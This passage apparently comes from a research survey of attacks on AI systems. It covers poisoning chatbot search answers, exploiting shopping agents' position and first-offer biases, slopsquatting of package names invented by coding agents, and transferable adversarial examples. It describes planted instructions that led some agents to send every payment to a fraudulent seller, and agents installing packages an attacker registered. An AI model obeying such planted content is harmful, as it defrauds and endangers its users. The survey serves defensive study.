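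Liu and colleagues compared matching articles on frequently cited and rarely cited platforms, and found that the choice of platform mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a frequently cited platform had more effect than many on a rarely cited one, where the best result took 20 posts. Forty posts on a blog the researchers hosted themselves got no citations within a week. Under PageRank, a thousand obscure pages could raise a target's ranking, but in this test posting on an established site worked better.

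The researchers deleted the 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later. They also paid a commercial service $14 to promote an invented research topic. The service published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited a post within an hour. This single purchase shows that such services exist and can work, but not how often they work.

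In February 2026 the BBC published a similar test by the journalist Germain, *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. Germain spent 20 minutes writing a page that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and posted it on a personal website. The page put Germain first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI summaries at the top of Google's results were repeating the page's claims, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Google told the BBC that its ranking systems keep search results 99% free of spam and that it was working to address attempts to game them. OpenAI said it takes steps to disrupt covert efforts to influence its tools.

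Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that the subject was easy to dominate because hardly anyone searches for hot-dog-eating journalists. The hoax is good evidence that one page can supply an answer when nothing contradicts it, but it doesn't give much reason to think one page could change what chatbots say about a well-covered subject.

### The Pravda network

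The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots in this way is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, suspected that the network was aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. It estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database.

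NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025). NewsGuard presented this as evidence of "LLM grooming", which means publishing false claims so that language models will learn them in training or find them in searches.

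In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reached a very different result. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to websites linked to the Kremlin. They concluded that references to these websites appear where reliable sources are missing, and found little evidence of grooming. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes an informal check of two of the claims NewsGuard tested, that Ukrainian fighters burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that President Zelenskyy banned Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot both called the claims false and linked to fact-checks.

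The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked only about stories the network was known to have spread, so its 33.55% measures how chatbots handled some of those stories. Neither audit used a representative sample of what people ask, so neither figure measures the share of ordinary answers that the network affects. Both also tested finished chatbots, which makes it hard to tell whether a false claim came from training or from a web search.

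The two explanations are also partly compatible. Lawfare argues that some of these failures are side effects of false stories spreading across the web, while others result from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Experiments by Guerra and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit an information gap. A network that publishes millions of articles has many chances to be the only source on some obscure claim, even if it has little influence on subjects that other outlets cover well.

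## Shopping agents and the sellers who write for them

A person who reads a manipulated search answer can still check it before spending money. A shopping agent compares products for its user and may also buy one, so a seller who can predict its choices may make a sale without persuading any human. The shared signal is the product listing, which every agent looking for that kind of product reads.

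### The ACES experiments

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to measure what influences these choices. The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose a good product for a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading models in mid-2025.

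The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and attached tags at random. The tags were "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) and a notice that only a few items remained. Because the changes were random, the researchers could separate the effect of a position or tag from that of the product's quality.

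They then fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the contributions of its position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product's own appeal. The probability that the agent chooses product j is

exp(Uj) / [exp(U1) + … + exp(U8)]

The model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each product's score. The probability that the agent chooses a product is that product's result divided by the sum of the results for all products. Adding β to one product's score multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it by e^β.

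For Claude, moving a product from the bottom row to the top row added 1.224 to its score, which multiplied its odds of being chosen by exp(1.224), or 3.4. If Claude chose a product 10% of the time in the bottom row, its odds were 1 to 9. In the top row they would be 3.4 to 9, a probability of 27%. The same move multiplied the odds by 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini.

The table shows how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published coefficients. Without position bias, every figure would be 12.5%.

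| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11.5% | 37.4% | 13.1% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27.0% | 12.4% | 8.1% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23.4% | 12.0% | 20.1% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15.4% | 12.2% | 17.1% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3.4% | 13.1% | 9.3% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 6.9% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
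| Bottom row, column 4 | 4.5% | 4.3% | 12.1% |

All three models favoured the top row but preferred different columns. The bias did not come from the screenshots. When the researchers supplied the products as a plain text list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini favoured the third.

Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference to position bias in Claude or GPT-4.1. In Gemini, it weakened the preference for the top row but strengthened the preference for the third column. Adding an instruction to prioritise price made all three models several times more sensitive to price and almost eliminated their preference for the "Overall Pick" tag, although some position bias remained. A buyer may therefore gain more by telling an agent what they want than by warning it about its biases.

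Under the original instructions, the "Overall Pick" tag raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 24% with Claude, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini. The "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8% and 9%. Paying for a better position can still be worthwhile. Even with the tag's penalty included, an advertisement that moves a product from the bottom row to the top multiplies its odds by 3.0 with Claude and 2.2 with GPT-4.1, but by only 1.08 with Gemini.

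Allouah and colleagues also converted these effects into equivalent price changes. When Claude was the shopping agent, a seller whose product moved to the top row could raise its price by 113% without losing sales. This figure is an extrapolation, because the experiment rarely changed a price by that much.

Demand concentrated on a few products in some categories. When only the products' positions varied, Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for each of the other two models. Some staplers never sold. The agents also missed simple bargains. When eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. Some agents dismissed the best offer as a display error or a temporary discount.

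### Rewriting a listing

Allouah and colleagues then tested whether a seller could use another AI agent to win more sales. They recorded 200 choices by each shopping agent in each category and randomly picked one product that had sold. They gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and the sales figures, and asked it to improve the product's title without inventing features. Then they repeated the 200 trials with the new title and the same shuffled positions.

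One rewrite significantly raised the product's share of sales in 25% of the experiments. The average gain across all experiments was 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

The largest gain with GPT-4.1 was for a desk pad, whose share rose by 21.8 points. The new title mentioned the pad's size, material and non-slip, waterproof surface earlier and dropped some repetition. Sales figures from GPT-4.1 had guided the rewrite. The pad's share rose by 5.3 points with Claude and by 2.0 with Gemini, although the Gemini gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

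Only one seller rewrote a listing in each experiment. If every seller did, many of the gains would cancel out, much as the benefits of rewriting pages for AI search shrank when competitors did it too.

### When models differ or change

Shopping agents differ, so a seller can't assume they will all respond the same way. With an equal mix of the three models, the top-left product would get about 21% of sales, compared with 37% if every agent ran on GPT-4.1. The desk pad's average gain would fall from 21.8 points to 9.7. But the mix gives little protection against a bias that all the models share, such as favoring the top row, which would still get about 70% of sales.

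A seller also has few models to study. According to the *2025 AI Agent Index*, nearly all the agents it covers rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

A model update can suddenly change the agents' preferences. During Allouah and colleagues' study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Placement in the top row reduced a product's odds of being chosen by about 7% in the preview but raised them by about 80% in the official release. The researchers describe this as a reversal, though the row made little difference in the preview.

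The update also changed which products sold best. The most popular office lamp went from a Torchstar to a Sunmory, and the most popular toilet paper from Cottonelle to Angel Soft. One Fitbit watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, although nothing about the watch or its competitors had changed. Such an update is a shock to demand that can move the purchases of everyone who uses the model in the same direction, without an attacker or any new information about the products.

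This instability gives buyers some protection against a seller who tunes a listing once and leaves it alone, but much less against one who keeps testing. In the ACES study, 200 choices were enough to measure a product's share, and a seller could repeat such a test after every update. Updates may even favour sellers who can afford regular testing over honest ones who cannot.

The preferences can also last long enough to exploit. Claude and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change between early August and late September 2025. Gemini's preference for the top row grew over the same period, even though the model's name stayed the same.

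### Later tests

Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report the same broad findings on a later poster for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which names newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Other work suggests that position bias depends heavily on how an agent searches and how long it reasons.

In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared human shopping records with 7,000 sessions by agents running on five models. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect products lower in the ranking, but the effect was smaller, and they inspected products in the middle least. Position affected which product they chose mainly when they were set to low reasoning effort. Wadi and Ma conclude that a product's displayed attributes may matter more than its placement when people delegate their search.

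People may be easier to steer by position than language models in other settings too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), people and language models chose independently from randomly ordered lists. Position bias was low for most of the models and higher for people.

These findings matter for economic models built on earlier tests. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a market in which platforms and sellers both exploit agents' biases. In this model, which is partly based on ACES, a top position can add 1.30 to a product's score, while differences in quality and price account for only about 0.15. Agents that search widely and reason for longer probably give position less weight.

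A different bias appeared when agents could negotiate. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft where customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid for an order. When the search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the one listed third 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors.

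Every model strongly favoured the first business to make an offer. First offers won between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many conditions third offers almost never won. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this by replying faster, without improving its price or service. A marketplace could reduce the advantage by collecting offers for a fixed period and showing them all together.

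Giving agents more choice often left customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted poor early offers. If so, sellers could profit by answering every request immediately, whether or not they can meet it.

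### Persuasion, exploitation and fraud

Much of what sellers do to influence buyers is legitimate. Honest persuasion gives an agent accurate information that its user would want it to consider, such as that a desk pad is waterproof. Exploiting a bias changes the agent's choice without telling it anything new about the product. Fraud relies on false claims, such as invented reviews. A planted instruction disguised as a system command is also deceptive, even if everything it says about the product is true.

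The ACES rewrites mentioned only real features, so they were closer to honest persuasion than to fraud. But they may also have exploited a bias. The experiment can't show whether the desk pad sold better because its title was clearer or because GPT-4.1 responds to certain words near the beginning.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) isolated the effect of wording by showing agents two matched products and adding a sales claim to one. The other had no added sentence, a neutral one or the same fact worded the opposite way. They raised the price of the product with the claim until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures how strongly the claim influenced the agent. They ran 113,472 trials on headphones and coffee machines, using seven models, most of them older, and balancing which product came first.

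In one comparison, the first product's listing said "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the second's said "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both give the same information, but the positive version supported one of the largest price increases in the study. This is clear evidence of a bias that a seller could exploit without lying.

The study also shows that counting choices can hide differences in strength between sales tactics. When prices were equal, six types of added wording each won at least 95% of choices. But the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

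These figures probably overstate the effect in a real shop, where products differ in many ways and a single sentence matters less. A claim that stock was running low helped a product in these two-way comparisons, but in ACES a similar notice had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to buy.

Bansal and colleagues tested how shopping agents respond to outright fraud. Some businesses in their market claimed fake Michelin honours, invented customer reviews or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others planted instructions telling agents to choose them, or false reports that rivals were under investigation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the strongest planted instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, planted instructions often diverted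 every payment to the dishonest business.

A model can resist fraud and still be easy to exploit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored the fake credentials but was among the models most likely to accept the first offer. A filter for false claims would not stop sellers from exploiting this tendency, because replying quickly involves no deception.

### How much agents buy

Agents still make a small share of purchases, and there is no reliable count. eMarketer forecast that AI platforms would account for $20.9 billion of US online retail sales in 2026, or 1.5% of the total, nearly four times the 2025 amount. That figure includes sales in which a person researched a product with a chatbot and then made the choice, so the share that agents choose and buy themselves must be smaller.

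Links from AI services brought just under 1% of visits to Walmart's site in January 2026, about twenty times their share 16 months earlier, according to data from the research firm Sensor Tower reported by the consultancy Arthur D. Little. In late 2025, even as Amazon, Google and OpenAI launched new shopping tools, Fortune (2025) still described autonomous buying as something forecasters expected to happen. Agents have made real deals on a small scale. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, volunteers exchanged goods on terms their Claude agents had negotiated.

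According to eMarketer, Amazon and Shopify have begun to limit outside shopping agents' access, and more shoppers use retailers' own assistants than services such as ChatGPT. If this continues, a retailer could control both the product ranking and the agent that reads it.

Sellers are already adapting their product pages for AI systems, though agents do not yet do most of the buying. Modern Retail's *AI forces retailers, brands to rethink their product pages* (2026) reports that companies are adding content for these systems and removing code that may hide parts of a page from them. Visits from AI bots grew more than fivefold between 2024 and 2025 across 200 retail sites tracked by the search company Botify.

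## Invented package names and coding agents

In the attacks described so far, the attacker put a signal where agents would read it. An attacker who knows where agents will go on their own can wait there instead. Coding agents make this possible when they try to install packages that do not exist.

### How slopsquatting works

Programmers build much of their software from packages, bundles of ready-made code for tasks such as reading a PDF. They download them from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The command "pip install" followed by a name fetches whatever package has that name on PyPI, and installing it can run its author's code on the user's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026).

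Language models that write code sometimes recommend a package that nobody has published. An attacker can collect such names by asking a model ordinary programming questions, then register one and fill the package with malicious code. When the model later suggests that name to someone else, the install command installs the attacker's package instead of failing. This attack is called slopsquatting. It is a variant of typosquatting, in which attackers register misspellings of popular package names.

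The attacker doesn't have to contact the victim or tamper with the model. Registering a package name is free, so the main expense is finding names that models are likely to invent. Churilov asked each of five models about 40,000 questions for roughly $1,160 in fees.

### Why repetition matters more than the error rate

The standard study of the problem is *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. Few answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million package names they collected, 19.7% did not exist in the registries. The rate averaged 5.2%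 for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

These rates are a poor measure of how useful the errors are to an attacker. Suppose developers ask each of two models for the same kind of tool 100,000 times. The first invents a package name 20% of the time but never repeats one, so it produces 20,000 different names, and an attacker who registers one of them can catch at most one request. The second invents a name only 2% of the time, but it is always the same name, so one registration can catch 2,000 requests.

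More generally, the expected number of installations from one registered name is

N × q × s

where N is the number of requests, q is the probability that the model gives that particular name, and s is the share of users or agents that install it without checking. If s is 10%, the second model yields 200 installations. The overall error rate is the sum of q over all invented names, but an attacker needs only a few names with a high q.

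Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name, ten times each, using four of the models. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. An attacker can therefore discard the one-off errors by repeating the prompt. The test used the exact same wording each time, but real users phrase their requests differently.

The security researcher Bar Lanyado found less repetition in an earlier test, described in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*. Lanyado asked four models 20 such questions 100 times each and reported repetition rates of 14% to 24%.

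In the study by Spracklen and colleagues, different models usually invented different package names, and 81% of the distinct names were each invented by only one model. Most were not simple misspellings, as only 13% were within two characters of a real package's name.

### What newer models do

In April 2026 Churilov ran the same prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek, the only open model of the five, invented 4.8%, more than either Claude model but within the range of the commercial models. Stronger models have come out since, and the test did not cover agents that look packages up before naming them.

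Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher. They counted many correct names as errors, because the name that Python code uses to load a package can differ from the name used to install it. The final version checked every name against the live registries.

All five models had 104 invented package names in common. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. Each shared name came up about 26 times on average, compared with fewer than two for the rest. An attacker who registers one of the shared names could reach users of every model in the test.

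Attackers can't register some of these names. Four belong to a section of npm where only one organisation can publish. PyPI also blocks certain names, and its security team told Churilov that 41 of the more than 100 Python names on an earlier list could still be registered under its rules.

An invented package name does no harm until someone installs a package with that name. In *Harmless Yet Harmful* (2026), three coding agents working with an ordinary set of instructions ran install commands for invented packages in less than 3.5% of cases. Agents also seldom add packages to existing projects. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that 1.3% of 26,760 code changes proposed by agents added a new package. The risk per task is therefore low, but an attacker can wait while agents perform a very large number of tasks.

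### Harmless demonstrations

Lanyado noticed that models often suggested installing "huggingface-cli", a plausible but wrong name for a real tool, and uploaded an empty package under that name. Lanyado also uploaded a package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. By Lanyado's count, the first package had more than 30,000 genuine downloads in three months. The Chinese company Alibaba included instructions to install it on a public project page. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000, and notes that it is unclear whether AI-generated code caused the downloads. People could have guessed the name or copied it from a page like Alibaba's.

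A second case has better evidence that agents were involved. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes claiming the npm name "react-codeshift" in January 2026. A model had apparently invented the name by combining those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name appeared in a set of AI-written skills (instruction files for agents), which people copied into 237 code repositories. Eriksen's empty package got about 74 downloads on the first day, then one to four a day. Downloads of unused packages normally drop to zero once scanners have looked at them, so Eriksen attributes the remaining downloads to agents following the instructions.

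The same method works for other things that agents fetch by name. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a user asks an agent to copy a code repository but gives only its short name, so the agent has to supply the owner's name to complete the address. For recent popular repositories, the tested models got the owner wrong in 92% of cases. The researchers placed repositories containing instructions at addresses that agents were likely to invent. Six coding tools fetched them and carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. With skills instead of repositories, three personal assistants did so in 40% to 100% of trials. Each test had only 10 or 20 trials.

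Agents can also pick up an unclaimed package name from a document. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found references to unclaimed resources in files that websites on 120 domains publish for AI agents. The researchers registered one of the unclaimed package names, and in less than an hour a Fortune 500 company's coding agent had contacted their server, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). The attack resembles slopsquatting, but the attacker only has to read the documentation, not predict a model's mistakes.

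### Malicious registrations

Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the 2,282 names that the five models invented, and found that 25 had appeared in a registry within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or to developers who chose the same name by chance. The malicious package does not prove slopsquatting, since its author may have chosen the name for some other reason. But the models had suggested the name before anyone registered it, which many reports of slopsquatting do not establish.

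The models also suggested the names of at least 23 malicious packages that the registries had removed before the test.

Larger campaigns have spread malware under plausible names. In August 2026, attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, which installed a remote-access program and a data stealer (Loupia, 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*). Red Hot Cyber's *100 Infostealer packages uploaded to NPM using AI hallucinations* describes an earlier npm campaign of about 100 packages, which the firm Koi Security discovered. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, gives Events Channel as another example of attackers using an invented name. That package had 168,000 downloads and was still available after it was reported.

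The malware in these campaigns is better documented than the role of AI. An attacker could have taken a plausible package name from a model's output or made it up. Download counts don't show which, because they include downloads by scanners and don't record whether a model recommended the package.

The clearest account of a near miss is second-hand. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, writes that an engineer at the software firm Softjourn almost installed a malicious package that a coding agent had recommended. The firm requires staff to check recommended packages by hand, and the engineer stopped when they saw that the project was only days old and had hardly any downloads.

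### Temperature and other ways to reduce invention

A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. At low temperatures, it nearly always picks the most likely next word. Spracklen and colleagues found that higher temperatures led to more invented names in all four models they tested. For OpenAI's models, the increase was slight between 0 and 1 and steep between 1 and 2, where GPT-3.5's rate of invented names reached 31.8%. At the highest settings, the open models named more invented packages than real ones.

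Lowering the temperature does not remove the errors most useful to an attacker. When the researchers excluded unlikely words without changing the temperature, the rate of invented names rose slightly, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most likely answer. A low temperature may therefore leave fewer invented names but make the remaining ones easier to predict. Adding randomness is a poor remedy because it produces more wrong names.

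The software in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) raises the temperature only after it finds a package in a model's code that looks invented. It then prompts the model again at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 before switching to another model. This can stop the model from repeating the same name, but each retry may produce a new invented name, so its packages need checking too.

Spracklen and colleagues tried three other remedies on two small open models: adding descriptions of relevant real packages to the prompt, having each model check its own suggestions, and training each model further on answers without invented names.

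| Remedy | Names invented by DeepSeek 6.7B | Names invented by CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Descriptions of real packages | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Further training | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Further training worked best but cut DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test from 51.4% to 25.3%. Giving the model information about real packages looks more practical. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a similar method reduced the average rate of invented package names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%, while always choosing the most likely word reduced it only to 19.3%.

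### Checking packages before installation

Checking that a package exists, the most common advice, fails once an attacker has registered the invented name. It catches only unregistered names, which would just have caused an error message. Even without an attack, the check can approve the wrong package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names from a recent paper on invented packages and found that all four existed on PyPI. One was "tabula", which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDFs. The PDF tool is called "tabula-py", but the "tabula" package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012.

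An allow-list is stricter than an existence check because it permits only packages that someone has approved, so it blocks a newly registered package even if the name sounds right. Spracklen and colleagues consider it more effective but blunt, since someone has to keep the list up to date. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is still writing them. The safety of such a monitor depends on its list of valid names, since one that accepted everything in a public registry would also accept an attacker's package.

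An organisation can also refuse packages published in the last few days or weeks, which gives scanners and other users time to find malware. This delay would have blocked the package in the Softjourn account. It works less well against an attacker who registers a name early and waits, or when a registry leaves a malicious package online, as npm did with Events Channel.

### Reserving the names first

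Defenders can put the same questions to the same models and block the likely names before anyone misuses them. A registry can prohibit a name or hold it with an empty placeholder, as npm does after removing some malicious packages. Thirteen of the 23 names with a malware history in Churilov's study already had such placeholders. Defenders can also claim names themselves, as Lanyado and Eriksen did. Microsoft's .NET registry reserves whole prefixes, such as "Microsoft" and "Google", so attackers could not use many of the .NET names that models invented in Lanyado's test.

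Because models repeat the same invented names, blocking a limited set of them is practical. Blocking the 104 shared names in Churilov's study would have covered 42% of the mentions of invented names, although the proportion could be lower for other questions and models. Blocking every invented name is much less practical, since Spracklen and colleagues found 205,474 distinct ones, and an honest developer might want some of them later.

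Registries can also log each failed request to install a package that does not exist, which gives them information outsiders lack. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) suggests that registries could use these logs to identify slopsquatting targets. The logs would show which missing packages people and agents request, whereas an attacker has to estimate this from a model's answers.

Publishing a list of likely names could help attackers as well as defenders. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident in April 2026 and stayed public for six months. People registered about 1% of the names on it, the same proportion as for names that were never public. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect, since it would have reliably detected only an increase to about 10% or more. The day before the leak, Churilov had sent the list privately to PyPI's security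 team and the security firm Socket, which let them review the names without giving the list to attackers.

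## Adversarial examples that fool many models

A slopsquatter relies on mistakes that models make on their own. An attacker can also cause mistakes with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Attackers often develop these inputs on a model they can study and then try them on models they can't. An attack transfers if it also works on a model it wasn't built against. The more often attacks transfer, the less protection a population gets from running on different models.

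### How small changes add up

The simplest kind of model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs, such as the brightness of 1,000 pixels, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker adds 0.1 to each input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.1 from each input with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, so together they add 1.0. If the attacker changed every input by 0.1 in a random direction, most of the effects would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.03.

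Now suppose a second model has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first model's on only 80% of inputs. The same change adds 0.8 to its score through the 800 matching inputs and subtracts 0.2 through the other 200, so the score rises by 0.6. In general, the score moves by

(2a − 1) × ε × m × n

where n is the number of inputs, ε is the size of each change, m is the size of the weights and a is the share of inputs on which the two models' signs agree. The attacker could raise the second model's score by the full 1.0 by changing each input by about 0.17 instead of 0.1. The attack fails completely only if the signs agree on half of the inputs or fewer, as they might if the models had nothing in common.

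### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first described adversarial examples for image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a particular wrong label. In one set of photographs, changes too small to notice made the network label every picture an ostrich.

The researchers then tested transfer on handwritten digits. They split 60,000 digits into two halves and trained a network on each, so the two networks had no training images in common. They altered new digits just enough to fool the first network every time. The second network got 5.9% of these altered digits wrong, compared with 2.4% for digits with random noise of about the same size. When the researchers made the changes about two-thirds larger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with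 2.7% for random noise of that size.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave much like the simple model above. Designers prefer networks that respond almost linearly because they are easier to train. If this explanation is right, an attacker can skip the slow search, work out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value increases the network's error, and change every pixel by the same small amount in that direction. This one-step method raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% on the task of distinguishing 3s from 7s. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong.

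Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that adversarial examples transfer because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. To test this, they gave a linear classifier images built to fool a neural network. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model agreed with the network in only 54.3% of such cases. They also combined the answers of twelve networks that differed only in their random starting points and the random choices made during training, but this gave little protection. Images designed to fool just one of the twelve still fooled the combination 87.9% of the time, compared with 91.1% for images designed to fool all of them.

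In all these attacks, the attacker had to see an image before working out how to alter it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single pattern, almost invisible to people, can make a network misclassify most natural images it is added to. These universal perturbations also work well on other networks. An attacker can therefore prepare one pattern in advance and use it against agents looking at different things.

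*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured how much the weaknesses of different models overlap. For two networks trained on handwritten digits, the examples that fooled both formed a 25-dimensional space, so an attacker had many independent directions in which to alter an image. The models also began to make mistakes at similar distances from a genuine image, which suggests that fooling one often takes about as large a change as fooling the other.

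### Why attacks transfer

Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they might be extremely rare but scattered so densely that one lies near almost every ordinary image. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain why separately trained networks so often make the same mistake on the same image. They argue that the direction in which an image is changed matters more than the exact image that results, and that similar models are fooled by changes in the same direction.

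Later measurements count against part of that account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks' outputs change as an image moves in the direction of a one-step attack. The response bent more often in that direction than in random ones, whereas the linear explanation predicts a straight line. This is strong evidence that the networks are less linear than Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, but weaker evidence against their explanation of transfer, because the same direction can fool two models even if neither responds to it linearly.

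Another explanation is that models rely on the same weak features, patterns that help to predict the right label but mean nothing to people, such as a faint texture that is more common in photographs of dogs. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT tested a version of this idea in 2019. They altered images slightly so that a network mistook, for example, a dog for a cat, then labelled the dog "cat" and trained a new network only on images like this. The labels looked wrong to people, but the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so it must have learned from patterns that people don't notice.

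The linear and weak-feature explanations can both be partly right, and both imply that changing a model's design may not help much if the training data stay the same. Attempts to repair a Go program tested this.

### The strategy that beat KataGo

Go is a board game in which players place stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. An opponent can change KataGo's input only by making legal moves, but can choose moves that lead to positions it evaluates incorrectly.

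Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find moves that exploit the Go program KataGo. Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When planning ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It therefore needed to run a copy of KataGo but not to see its network's weights.

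The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without exploring possible future moves. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

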